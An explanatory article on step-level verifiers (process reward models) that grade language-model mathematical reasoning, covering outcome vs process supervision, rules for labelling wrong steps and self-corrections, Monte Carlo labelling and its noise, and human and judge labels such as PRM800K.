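# Step-level verifiers for long chains of model reasoning

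## What is a step-level verifier, and when does a step count as wrong?

A step-level verifier is a language model that grades another language model's reasoning one step at a time. Language models do better on mathematics and similar tasks when they write out their reasoning before the answer, and a grader can then check that reasoning as well as the answer. The solver, which many papers call the policy or the generator, is the model that writes the reasoning. Its trace is everything it writes on one problem, including abandoned attempts. A step is a part of the trace that gets its own grade, usually a paragraph.

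Developers either have a solver write many solutions and keep the one the verifier grades highest, or train the solver to write steps that earn high grades. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the final answer is correct and people can mostly agree on whether a line of algebra is valid.

Checking only the final answer misses some bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The solver worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The answer is correct, so a grader that checks only answers passes the solution. This kind of grader also doesn't work when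 nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Grading answers and grading steps

Cobbe and colleagues introduced verifiers in 2021 to grade answers to grade-school word problems, and *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, still places their work at the start of this line of research. Their kind of verifier, now called an outcome reward model (ORM), gives one grade to a complete solution. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), it takes a question q and a response x and returns p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is right. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers with a key.

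A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. The labels can come from people or an automated process, and early researchers paid people to write them. The two founding papers, now mainly of historical interest, examined whether these labels were worth the cost.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. At test time, the solver wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a verifier chose among them. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. Trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, was 3.5% for the PRM and 4.4% for the outcome reward model.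 This gap was much smaller than the disagreement among the human raters.

Changing the solver's own training made a larger difference, though again a noisy one. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% contained wrong steps when the solver was trained only on whether its answers were right, compared with 11.4% when it was trained to imitate human-written solutions. Yet the two solvers gave wrong final answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%).

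Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome reward model, which had never seen a step label, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77%. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than computing the answer internally, and they warned that the effect might be peculiar to this kind of problem. In mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other domains bad behaviour can help a system reach a highly rated outcome, so the results of supervising steps and supervising outcomes should differ more there.

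About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a much clearer result in favour of step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The OpenAI team worked on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems, with verifiers built on GPT-4 and about 800,000 human step labels (the PRM800K dataset). Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked one with the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote over answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

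The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, which confounded the comparison. So the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM provided the labels instead of humans, and the small verifiers trained on identical solutions with only the form of supervision varied. Step supervision did better at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, since a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of answer supervision.

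Neither paper is evidence about current solvers. The solutions were short, and Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned their solver to put each step on a new line so the steps would be easy to separate.

### Two forms of verifier

The commonest PRM is a language model with a small scoring layer (a "head") in place of the part that predicts the next word. It computes

r_t = R(problem, steps 1 to t),

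where r_t is the grade at step t. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1:t)): the network f turns the problem x and the steps so far into a number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. In training, each r_t meets a label y_t, either a hard label (0 or 1) or a soft one (a fraction in between), and a standard loss such as −y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t) penalises the distance. The PRM needs only one pass over the solution, with a score read off at the end of each step. Since the network reads from left to right, r_t cannot depend on anything that the solver writes after step t. If the solver takes a step back three paragraphs later, the PRM has already graded it.

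A critic is a general language model prompted to judge steps in words. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave its critics the problem and the whole solution in numbered paragraphs, and asked for the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if none was wrong. A critic can therefore read later steps before judging an earlier one, and it can reason at length before giving its verdict. Generating that reasoning takes more time and compute than a single pass.

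Some newer verifiers fall between the two. They are trained on step labels, as a PRM is, but write a critique before they grade. The grade is often the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the step is correct. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), for example, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B writes a rationale for each step and labels the step valid or invalid, and a formula turns the labels into one normalised score for the solution.

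### From many step scores to one

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a verifier and a common way to test one. The solver writes N solutions, the verifier scores each, and researchers count how often the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer. In a variant, Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and then picked the highest-scoring solution that gave it. This cut their error by about one percentage point. Lightman and colleagues tried a similar method and saw no noticeable gain.

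A PRM returns a list of scores, though, and Best-of-N needs a single number. The usual choices are the product of the step scores, the lowest of them, or the last. Take two five-step solutions to the same problem, with invented scores:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
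| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

B has the higher product because its one doubtful step lowers the product less than A's five mildly doubtful steps do. A has the higher minimum because B contains the weakest step. Last-step scoring ranks B higher and does not use step 3. If B's score for step 3 were 0.60, B's product would drop to 0.54, below A's, but the last-step ranking would not change.

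The product also penalises longer solutions. If A had ten steps, each scoring 0.90, its product would be 0.35, while its minimum and last score would be unchanged. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias and found it slight on their short solutions. Choosing solutions by product gave a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, and choosing by minimum did so on 77.6%. When they counted steps that their labellers had called "neutral" as wrong, the product scored 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. The bias is larger for long traces, since 200 steps scoring 0.99 each have a product of only 0.13.

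How a solution is split into steps matters for the same reason. Most systems split at blank lines, and solvers differ a good deal in how often they leave one. While preparing *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were split into fragments and others had several inferences in one long paragraph, so they had a language model divide all of them into comparable steps before any human saw them.

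Best-of-N tests a verifier only indirectly. The result depends heavily on the solver that supplied the candidates, and a verifier may pick a correct answer without having noticed which steps were bad. Zheng and colleagues, in *ProcessBench*, therefore asked for the location of the error. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the first wrong step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes without complaint. First-error F1 is their harmonic mean:

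F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A PRM that the team trained on PRM800K located the first error in 48.0% of flawed solutions to MATH problems and accepted 90.1% of the error-free ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two figures, is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6, while their ordinary average is 69.1. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays closer to the lower figure. A verifier that accepted every solution would average 50 but have an F1 of zero.

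The 48.0% figure does not separate two kinds of failure. In some of the other flawed solutions, the PRM missed the error by accepting the wrong step as correct. In others, it may have raised a false alarm by flagging a correct step before reaching the real error. For a PRM that returns fractions, the balance between misses and false alarms also depends on the threshold below which a score counts as "wrong".

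### When a step is wrong

Human labelling instructions differ on what counts as a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step "where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues labelled a step negative unless it was correct, reasonable in context and made up of computations that a reader could easily verify, so a step with a true result could fail if it was hard to see how the result was reached. The *ProcessBench* instructions list mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, along with errors of completeness, such as a missing condition or justification. A step that states a true result but leaves out a needed justification is therefore an error under the *ProcessBench* instructions, but probably not under the definition Uesato and colleagues used.

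The deeper disagreement concerns what comes after an error. Suppose the problem is: given 3x − 4 = 5, find x² + 2x. The correct value is x = 3 and the answer is 15. The solver writes:

1. Adding 4 to both sides gives 3x = 9.
2. Dividing by 3 gives x = 2.
3. So x² = 4.
4. And 2x = 4.
5. The sum is 8.

Step 2 is wrong by any standard. Steps 3 to 5 apply valid algebra to the wrong value. Step 3, for example, follows from step 2, but its claim is false because x² is 9. Whoever labels it has to decide whether to judge the step by its reasoning or by the truth of its claim. Zheng and colleagues use the same error, x = 2 instead of x = 3, in *ProcessBench* to show why the correctness of such steps is hard to settle.

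**Judging the step alone.** A labeller who asks only whether each step follows from what comes before it marks step 2 wrong and the other four right. This identifies the step where the error was made. It also catches any later, independent error, which is useful when the labels will serve as training rewards. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over images and text, accordingly has separate tasks for finding the first error and finding all errors. The drawback is that step 5 is marked right even though it states a wrong answer.

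**Judging the whole prefix.** Here the label at step t instead indicates whether steps 1 to t contain any error. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step before the first major mistake correct and every step from that mistake on incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the rule by setting y = 1 for a prefix that contains an error and y = 0 otherwise, and requiring that y never fall as the prefix grows. In the example, steps 2 to 5 are all labelled "wrong".

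*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) builds the same idea into a verifier whose scores should drop at the first error and stay low. The paper illustrates this with two worked cases and criticizes a rival verifier for giving high scores after a fatal error. Those high scores are wrong only under the prefix rule, because a verifier that judges each step alone should score step 3 highly.

**Stopping at the first error.** Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by not labelling any steps after the first wrong one. This simplified their comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels for a flawed solution then add only the location of the first mistake. It also reduced the labelling work, since labellers could stop reading there. First-error F1 likewise ignores later steps. However, a verifier trained on such labels gets no labelled examples of steps that follow an error, so its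 training doesn't determine what it should return for steps 3 to 5.

**Labelling steps by whether they depend on the error.** *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels every step, and judges those after the first mistake by whether they depend on it. A step that builds on the mistake is wrong, which the paper calls error propagation. A step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach free of it, is right, which the paper calls error cessation. For the five steps above, this gives the same labels as the prefix rule, with one step right and four wrong.

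How step scores should be combined depends on the labeling rule. A PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error learns to estimate the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were. Multiplying those chances gives the probability that the whole solution is right, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their score. Under the prefix rule, each score already covers all the earlier steps, so the last prefix alone determines the label of the entire trace, as Jia and colleagues point out. Multiplying these scores would count the same early doubt several times. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 mean a 90% chance that the solution is sound, but their product is 0.77.

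### An error that the solver withdraws

Now let the solver notice the slip. Steps 1 to 3 stand as before, and the trace continues:

4. Check: 3 × 2 is 6, not 9, so x = 3.
5. Then x² + 2x = 9 + 6 = 15.

This is self-correction, in which the model notices and repairs an error from earlier in the trace. The answer is now right, and each of the four rules labels the steps differently.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 (x = 2) | Step 3 (x² = 4) | Step 4 (withdraws x = 2) | Step 5 (answer 15) |
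|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the step alone | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Judge the whole prefix | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stop at the first error | right | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Mark what rests on the error | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Self-correction causes the most trouble for the prefix rule, which marks as wrong both the line that finds the mistake and the line that states the correct answer. After a mistake, the solver must start a new trace before any step can count as correct again. Jia and colleagues restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction and adapt it to self-correction in an appendix. This restriction mattered little when solvers wrote six or eight steps straight to an answer, but it matters more for solvers that routinely recheck their own work.

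Suppose a verifier reproduced each set of labels perfectly, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Product and minimum scoring would then give this trace zero under every rule that labels it to the end, the same as the trace that ended in 8. Last-step scoring distinguishes the two traces only with labels that mark a step wrong when it depends on the error, so the trace ending in 8 gets 0 and the trace ending in 15 gets 1. With step-alone labels, both get 1, and with prefix labels, both get 0. Even with the labels that work, the result depends entirely on the score of the last step. A zero for the corrected trace is not always a mistake. A developer who wants the best available answer should keep that trace, but an editor who wants a proof with no false lines should send it back.

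All four rules count step 2 as wrong, but labellers sometimes need to be told to mark such a step incorrect. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives a language model the step and the reasoning that followed it, and asks whether the step is correct. The prompt tells the model to mark the step incorrect if later reasoning repaired a flaw in it, even if the trace reaches the correct answer, and to ignore small corrections unrelated to that flaw. Without such an instruction, a method that judged steps by the final answer would accept x = 2, because this trace reaches 15.

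## What does Monte Carlo labelling measure?

Monte Carlo labelling grades a step by the answers that follow from it. A model continues the solution from that step several times, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. (Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling.) The method can therefore accept a wrong step if later steps tend to correct it. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so these labels are much cheaper than human ones.

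### How a step gets its label

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that later work usually follows. It needs a problem with a known answer, a*, and a solution that a solver has written. For each step t, the procedure is:

1. Cut the solution after step t, keeping the problem and steps 1 to t.
2. Have a second model, the completer, continue from there to a final answer. Do this K times. The completer samples its words at random, so the continuations differ.
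3. Compare the K answers, a_1 to a_K, with a*.
4. Turn the result into a label, which can be soft or hard.

Soft label: y_t = (number of continuations with a_k = a*) / K

Hard label: y_t = 1 if a_k = a* for at least one k, and 0 otherwise

If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The hard label, though it looks lenient, would be justified if a wrong step put the right answer out of reach. A single successful completion would then prove the step sound, and failed completions would show only that the completer makes mistakes. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* gives roughly this justification, explicitly setting aside false positives.

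Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and K = 8 to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer", and trained their verifier on hard labels because that let them keep an ordinary language model. After each step, the verifier predicts one of two special tokens, which stand for "has potential" and "no potential" and describe the labels more accurately than "right" and "wrong" would.

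Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps from GSM8K solutions that they had marked by hand. With K = 4, the hard labels were 86% accurate using a 70-billion-parameter completer and 85% accurate using a 13-billion-parameter one. Older methods that matched each step against a reference solution were between 61% and 76% accurate. With only 160 steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. The test also favoured the labels, because the problems were easy and the completer had trained on the same questions. When the team removed those questions from its training data, the labels got noticeably worse.

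### The completer's chance of success

Let p be the probability that the completer reaches a* from steps 1 to t. The soft label is an estimate of p, and it gets more exact as K grows. The hard label equals 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Neither expression contains a term for whether step t is correct. Correctness affects the label only by raising or lowering p, which also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is and how capable the completer is.

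If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all K = 8 independent continuations fail with probability 0.9^8 = 0.43, in which case the correct step is labelled "wrong". If the completer recovers 30% of the time from a wrong step in an easier problem, at least one of the eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^8 = 0.94, in which case the wrong step is labelled "right".

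More sampling helps with the first problem and aggravates the second. The table gives the probability that a step receives the hard label "right":

| Completer's chance of success from the step | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With 32 continuations, the correct step in the hard problem and the wrong step in the easier one both pass almost always. Even a wrong step from which the completer recovers one time in twenty passes 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hand-labelled sample. The accuracy of hard labels fell as K rose above 4, and they suspected that larger values of K were letting wrong steps through. Requiring more than one success would reject more wrong steps, but also more correct steps in hard problems.

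Soft labels need no threshold, but they can still rank a wrong step above a correct one. Of the two steps above, the correct one would get a label near 0.1 and the wrong one a label near 0.3, and sampling more continuations would not fix the order. Evidence is mixed on which kind of label trains the better verifier. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set, against 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

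*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the confusion as one between PRMs and value models. A PRM should judge the current step regardless of what follows, while a value model predicts the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Monte Carlo labels estimate this chance, and in the paper's experiments, PRMs trained on them located errors less accurately than PRMs trained on judge or human labels.

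The earlier algebra problem shows how much a step's label depends on the completer. The equation has become 3x = 9, and the solver writes x = 2. A completer that takes earlier lines as given will work out 4 + 4 and answer 8 every time, so the step gets a soft label of 0. A completer that routinely substitutes its value back into the equation will get 6 instead of 9, change x to 3 and answer 15. The same step then gets a label close to 1, even though it is still wrong.

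With the first completer, the labels would match the rule that marks a step by whether it depends on the error, giving 0 while x = 2 stands and 1 once the solver withdraws it. With the second, they would match none of the labelling rules, because all of the rules count x = 2 as wrong. Switching to a stronger completer therefore means that fewer correct steps are labelled wrong on hard problems, but more wrong steps may be labelled right. If a completer nearly always caught its mistakes, almost every step in a problem it can solve would be labelled right, and the labels would give very little information about where the errors are.

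Monte Carlo labelling can pass a step that contains an error even when the completer doesn't correct it. In the face-mask problem, the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" leads to 12, the correct answer, so a continuation that relies on this claim counts as a success. A true claim with a missing justification doesn't reduce the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer either, though it counts as an error under the *ProcessBench* instructions.

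### How noisy the labels are

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of labelling error in the 3,400 human-labelled solutions of *ProcessBench*. It used four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with eight continuations per step, and took the first step from which no continuation succeeded as the predicted location of the error. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning, and *SCAN* calls its success rate on these attempts the completer's self-confidence.

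Predictions that came too early, before the real error, were concentrated on problems that the completer seldom solved, where it failed even from correct steps. Predictions came too late when the completer could repair the first error and failed only after further errors had accumulated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a capable mathematics model, the late predictions clustered on the problems it solved most often. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were spread more evenly. Accurate labels were most common where self-confidence was high, so a capable completer reduces the noise overall. But the labelling errors that remain on those problems are mostly late predictions, which train a verifier to accept wrong steps.

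Ding and colleagues propose a correction that uses only the completer's own results. They keep the problems with high self-confidence and divide each step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. Suppose 30% of the continuations from a step succeed. If the completer also solves the whole problem 30% of the time, the step has not lowered the chance of success, and its label becomes 1. If the completer solves the whole problem 90% of the time, the label becomes 0.33. The team applies this correction from two steps before the predicted error, because the real error often comes slightly before the predicted one. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

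A verifier trained on 197,000 of these samples reached an average first-error F1 of 59.1 on *ProcessBench*. The abstract compares this with the 19.9 scored by the base model when it was prompted as a critic, so the difference doesn't show how much the denoising contributed. In ablations, verifiers trained on the raw labels did worse and soon began to overfit the noise. The verifier trained on denoised labels still rejected many sound solutions to hard problems. It passed 90.7% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems, but only 47.8% of those to olympiad problems.

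*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven Qwen2.5 completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two sets of labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on the completer. Larger completers didn't do much better. Agreement was 63.1% for the 32-billion-parameter general model and 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. These figures are far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, probably because the problems are harder. The test is also more realistic, since PRM800K covers the kind of competition problem on which developers want to use a verifier.

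The team then tried to fix the labels that self-correction had spoiled. The 7-billion-parameter language-model judge described earlier checked whether each successful continuation later corrected step t. If it did, the continuation counted as a failure for that step, so a wrong step now passes only if some continuation succeeds without correcting it. Agreement with the human labels rose for all seven completers, but only to between 66.7% and 71.0% across this judge and a larger one.

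A second stage dealt with the remaining noise during training. The team trained a PRM on the filtered labels and had it score the same steps. Where its score differed from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaced the label, and training started again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. All the PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same 128,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step. The first two columns of results below are averages over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, calculated from the paper's results, and the last is the paper's reported average F1.

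| Training labels | First error located | Sound solutions passed | Average first-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hard labels | 20.1% | 71.3% | 30.4 |
| After the self-correction filter | 35.2% | 72.5% | 44.3 |
| After the filter and label replacement | 47.4% | 74.3% | 57.4 |

(The separate accuracies for the filtered version imply an average F1 of about 47, a little above the reported 44.3. The order of the three verifiers is the same either way.)

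Nearly all of the improvement comes from finding more errors. This is expected of the filter, since it can only turn successes into failures. The second stage was meant to recover correct steps that the completer had failed to finish, but the share of sound solutions that passed rose by less than two points. On the olympiad problems, that share stayed at about 60%. Self-correction therefore explains a large part of the missed errors, but removing it leaves most of the false alarms.

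One of the paper's examples shows a missed error of this kind. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solver correctly finds 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with filtered labels and to 35.8 after the second stage. A completer that tried to factor 481 would have found the mistake and reached the right answer, and the raw labels would then have credited the false claim.

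The method is no longer purely Monte Carlo, because a language model reads the steps before they are labelled, and in the second stage the verifier's judgments replace some of the labels. The results show that raw success counts were a poor guide on these problems, but they don't show that counting successes could label steps well without the language model and the verifier.

### What the labels cost

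Each step needs its own K continuations, and each continuation runs to the end of the solution. Suppose that a solution has T steps of L tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and that a continuation is as long as the part it replaces. Labelling every step then takes

K × L × T(T − 1) / 2 tokens.

With K = 8 and steps of 100 tokens, labelling a 10-step solution takes 8 × 100 × 45 = 36,000 tokens of continuation. Labelling a 200-step trace takes 8 × 100 × 19,900, or about 16 million. The trace is 20 times as long but takes about 440 times as many tokens to label. Labelling a collection the size of *Math-Shepherd*, with about 440,000 solutions, would take about 16 billion tokens if each solution had 10 steps and about 7 trillion if each had 200.

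The paper that introduced that method already listed the computation required as a limitation when its solutions were short, though it described the method as much cheaper than human labelling. Ding and colleagues avoided most of the computation by labelling steps only in solutions with wrong answers. They accepted solutions with correct answers as sound without further checks if the completer was good at the problem. This keeps some bad reasoning in the training data, including cases like the face-mask solution.

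*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a Google paper, makes a larger saving with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If all of them fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the remaining part until that part is short enough to count as one step.

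This takes about log₂ M checks for a solution of M steps, where the original method takes M. A 200-step trace needs 8 checks, so it needs 64 continuations instead of 1,600. Under the same assumptions as before, those 64 continuations use 0.2 to 1.1 million tokens, depending on where the error is.

OmegaPRM also reuses its continuations. If three of eight continuations from step 4 succeed, the other five are flawed solutions whose start appears sound, and the algorithm can search each for its own first error. The solutions form a tree that branches where continuations diverge. The algorithm first searches continuations that failed from a point where most others succeeded, since they contain mistakes the solver should have been able to avoid. It gives lower priority to very long ones. With the same amount of computing, the original method produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million.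 The team trained its verifier on a random tenth of OmegaPRM's labels.

The halving step assumes that the labels contain no false positives or false negatives, as the paper acknowledges. Long traces with self-correction break that assumption. In a 200-step trace with an error at step 30, a correction at step 60 and a fatal mistake at step 150, the completer can still succeed from step 100, so the search moves to the second half and never examines step 30. The search can also go wrong by chance. If the completer has a 10% chance of success from a correct midpoint, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time. The algorithm then searches the first half and cannot return to the real error in the second. The full method would at least have labelled the other steps, which might have revealed the inconsistency.

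Both versions need an answer key. The Google team lists this as a limitation and says open-ended tasks would need a different form of the method.

### When the chance of success is the right quantity

A developer who uses a verifier to guide a search may care less about whether a step is correct. In beam search, for example, the solver proposes several next steps, the verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the solver continues only from those with the highest scores. A correct step that does not help the solver reach an answer wastes computing time, while an error that the solver reliably fixes does little harm. If the solver is also the completer, the labels' dependence on the completer is an advantage, because the labels then describe what this solver can finish.

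Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, make this argument by analogy with A*, a classic algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a network. A* ranks a partial route by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. The team's verifier likewise has two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct and learns from labels that the language model DeepSeek-V3 assigned. The other estimates the chance of reaching the right answer and learns, in the main version, from soft Monte Carlo labels with eight continuations per step. The final score is a weighted sum:

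f = g + βh,

where g is the correctness score, h is the estimated chance of success and β sets the balance between them.

The combined verifier chose better final answers than a verifier trained on either signal alone. A solver based on Qwen2.5-7B generated 512 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The combined verifier picked a correct answer on 63.4% of the problems, compared with 60.4% for a verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd*-style labels and 58.4% for one trained on correctness alone. Averaged over three test sets and three numbers of candidates, the combined verifier scored 68.3% and the two single-signal verifiers both scored 66.3%. So for choosing among finished solutions, an estimate of future success was about as useful as a judgement of the steps.

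Chen and colleagues also compared the signals on PRMBench, a test of error detection. The correctness model was better at catching errors in early steps, and the value model was better at catching those in late steps. One likely reason is that the completer has less room to recover from a mistake near the end, so its chance of success better indicates whether the step is right.

In beam search with a solver based on Llama-3.1-8B and a total of 100 samples, the combined verifier led to correct answers on 46.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 42.3% for correctness alone. This result supports adding the chance of success to a correctness score. The beam search experiments didn't include a verifier trained only on Monte Carlo labels, so they don't show whether the chance of success could guide a search by itself.

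## How do judge labels and human labels compare with Monte Carlo labels?

Human labels come from a person who reads each step and judges whether it is correct, and judge labels come from a language model that does the same. Neither method uses continuations, so a completer's later repair cannot cause a wrong step to be labelled correct. The labels depend instead on how well the person or model follows the mathematics. In the main controlled comparison, verifiers trained on human labels located errors best, followed by those trained on judge labels and then those trained on raw Monte Carlo labels. However, a verifier trained on cleaned Monte Carlo labels has since beaten one trained on human labels.

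### How people labelled PRM800K

PRM800K is the human-labelled dataset that later papers usually compare their labels with. Lightman and colleagues credit the team at Scale, a data-labelling company, and many individual labellers for their work on it. Before the main phase, each labeller had to complete 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of ordinary work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

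The labellers saw the problem, the solution and the correct final answer. They did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. They could give a step one of three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
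- **Negative:** anything else.

The paper's main text describes the neutral label a little differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion. This category let the team decide later whether to count such steps as correct.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, the solver wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues also chose to stop there because, without an answer key, a person can only show that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake, so recording where the first mistake is adds almost no work.

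The team selected solutions for labelling over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In each round, it ranked new solutions with its best PRM so far and gave the labellers the highest-scoring ones that had wrong answers. Nearly all of these contained an error that the PRM had failed to detect. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase ended correctly, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, since a flawed solution usually starts with correct steps. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM supplied the labels, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

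The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the team removed test questions and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. All the solutions came from one solver working on one collection of mathematics problems.

### What a judge sees and returns

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave their judge the problem and the whole solution in numbered paragraphs. They instructed it to analyse the paragraphs in order and recalculate where that helps. At the first error, the judge has to explain the mistake, suggest a correction and stop the analysis. It then concludes "Correct" or "Incorrect".

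The judge's prompt doesn't include the right answer. OpenAI's labellers had the answer, so when a solution ended in a different one, they knew it contained a mistake before they found it. A judge without the answer has to work out both whether there is a mistake and where it is.

Some teams use the final answer to help set the labels after the judge has rated the steps. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate steps as good, neutral or bad in solutions to problems that combine images and text. A neutral step, which has a minor flaw or gap, counted as correct if the solution reached the right answer and as wrong otherwise. The same flaw can therefore get either label depending on what the solver did later, although judge labelling was supposed to avoid this dependence. The team trained its PRM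 on a mix of 100,000 examples labelled this way and 100,000 labelled by Monte Carlo, so the experiment doesn't show which labels were better.

More recent work uses much stronger judges. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, a different group from the Qwen team, used GPT-5.6 to label possible next steps in mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 models. The judge sees the problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate step. It returns:

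- a validity rating (valid, minor issue or invalid)
- a progress rating (substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful)
- a final label (positive, neutral or negative)
- a confidence figure
- a justification of two to four sentences.

A step gets a positive label only if it makes substantial progress and has at most a minor flaw. A correct step that only repeats earlier work can therefore be negative, and a step that corrects an earlier error can be positive. The team used these labels to steer the solver towards productive steps and did not train a verifier on them.

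Two computer science PhD annotators reviewed 200 of the labels, half positive and half negative. They checked whether the judge's justification was correct and whether it supported the label. One accepted 92% and the other 89%, and both accepted 86.5%. Both rejected the same 11 labels. If their rejections were independent, they would have both rejected only about two, so those 11 probably have real faults.

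The 86.5% figure is probably too high. The reviewers read the judge's argument before deciding, which can make a plausible mistake easier to accept. The sample also left out steps the judge had called neutral, which are the borderline cases.

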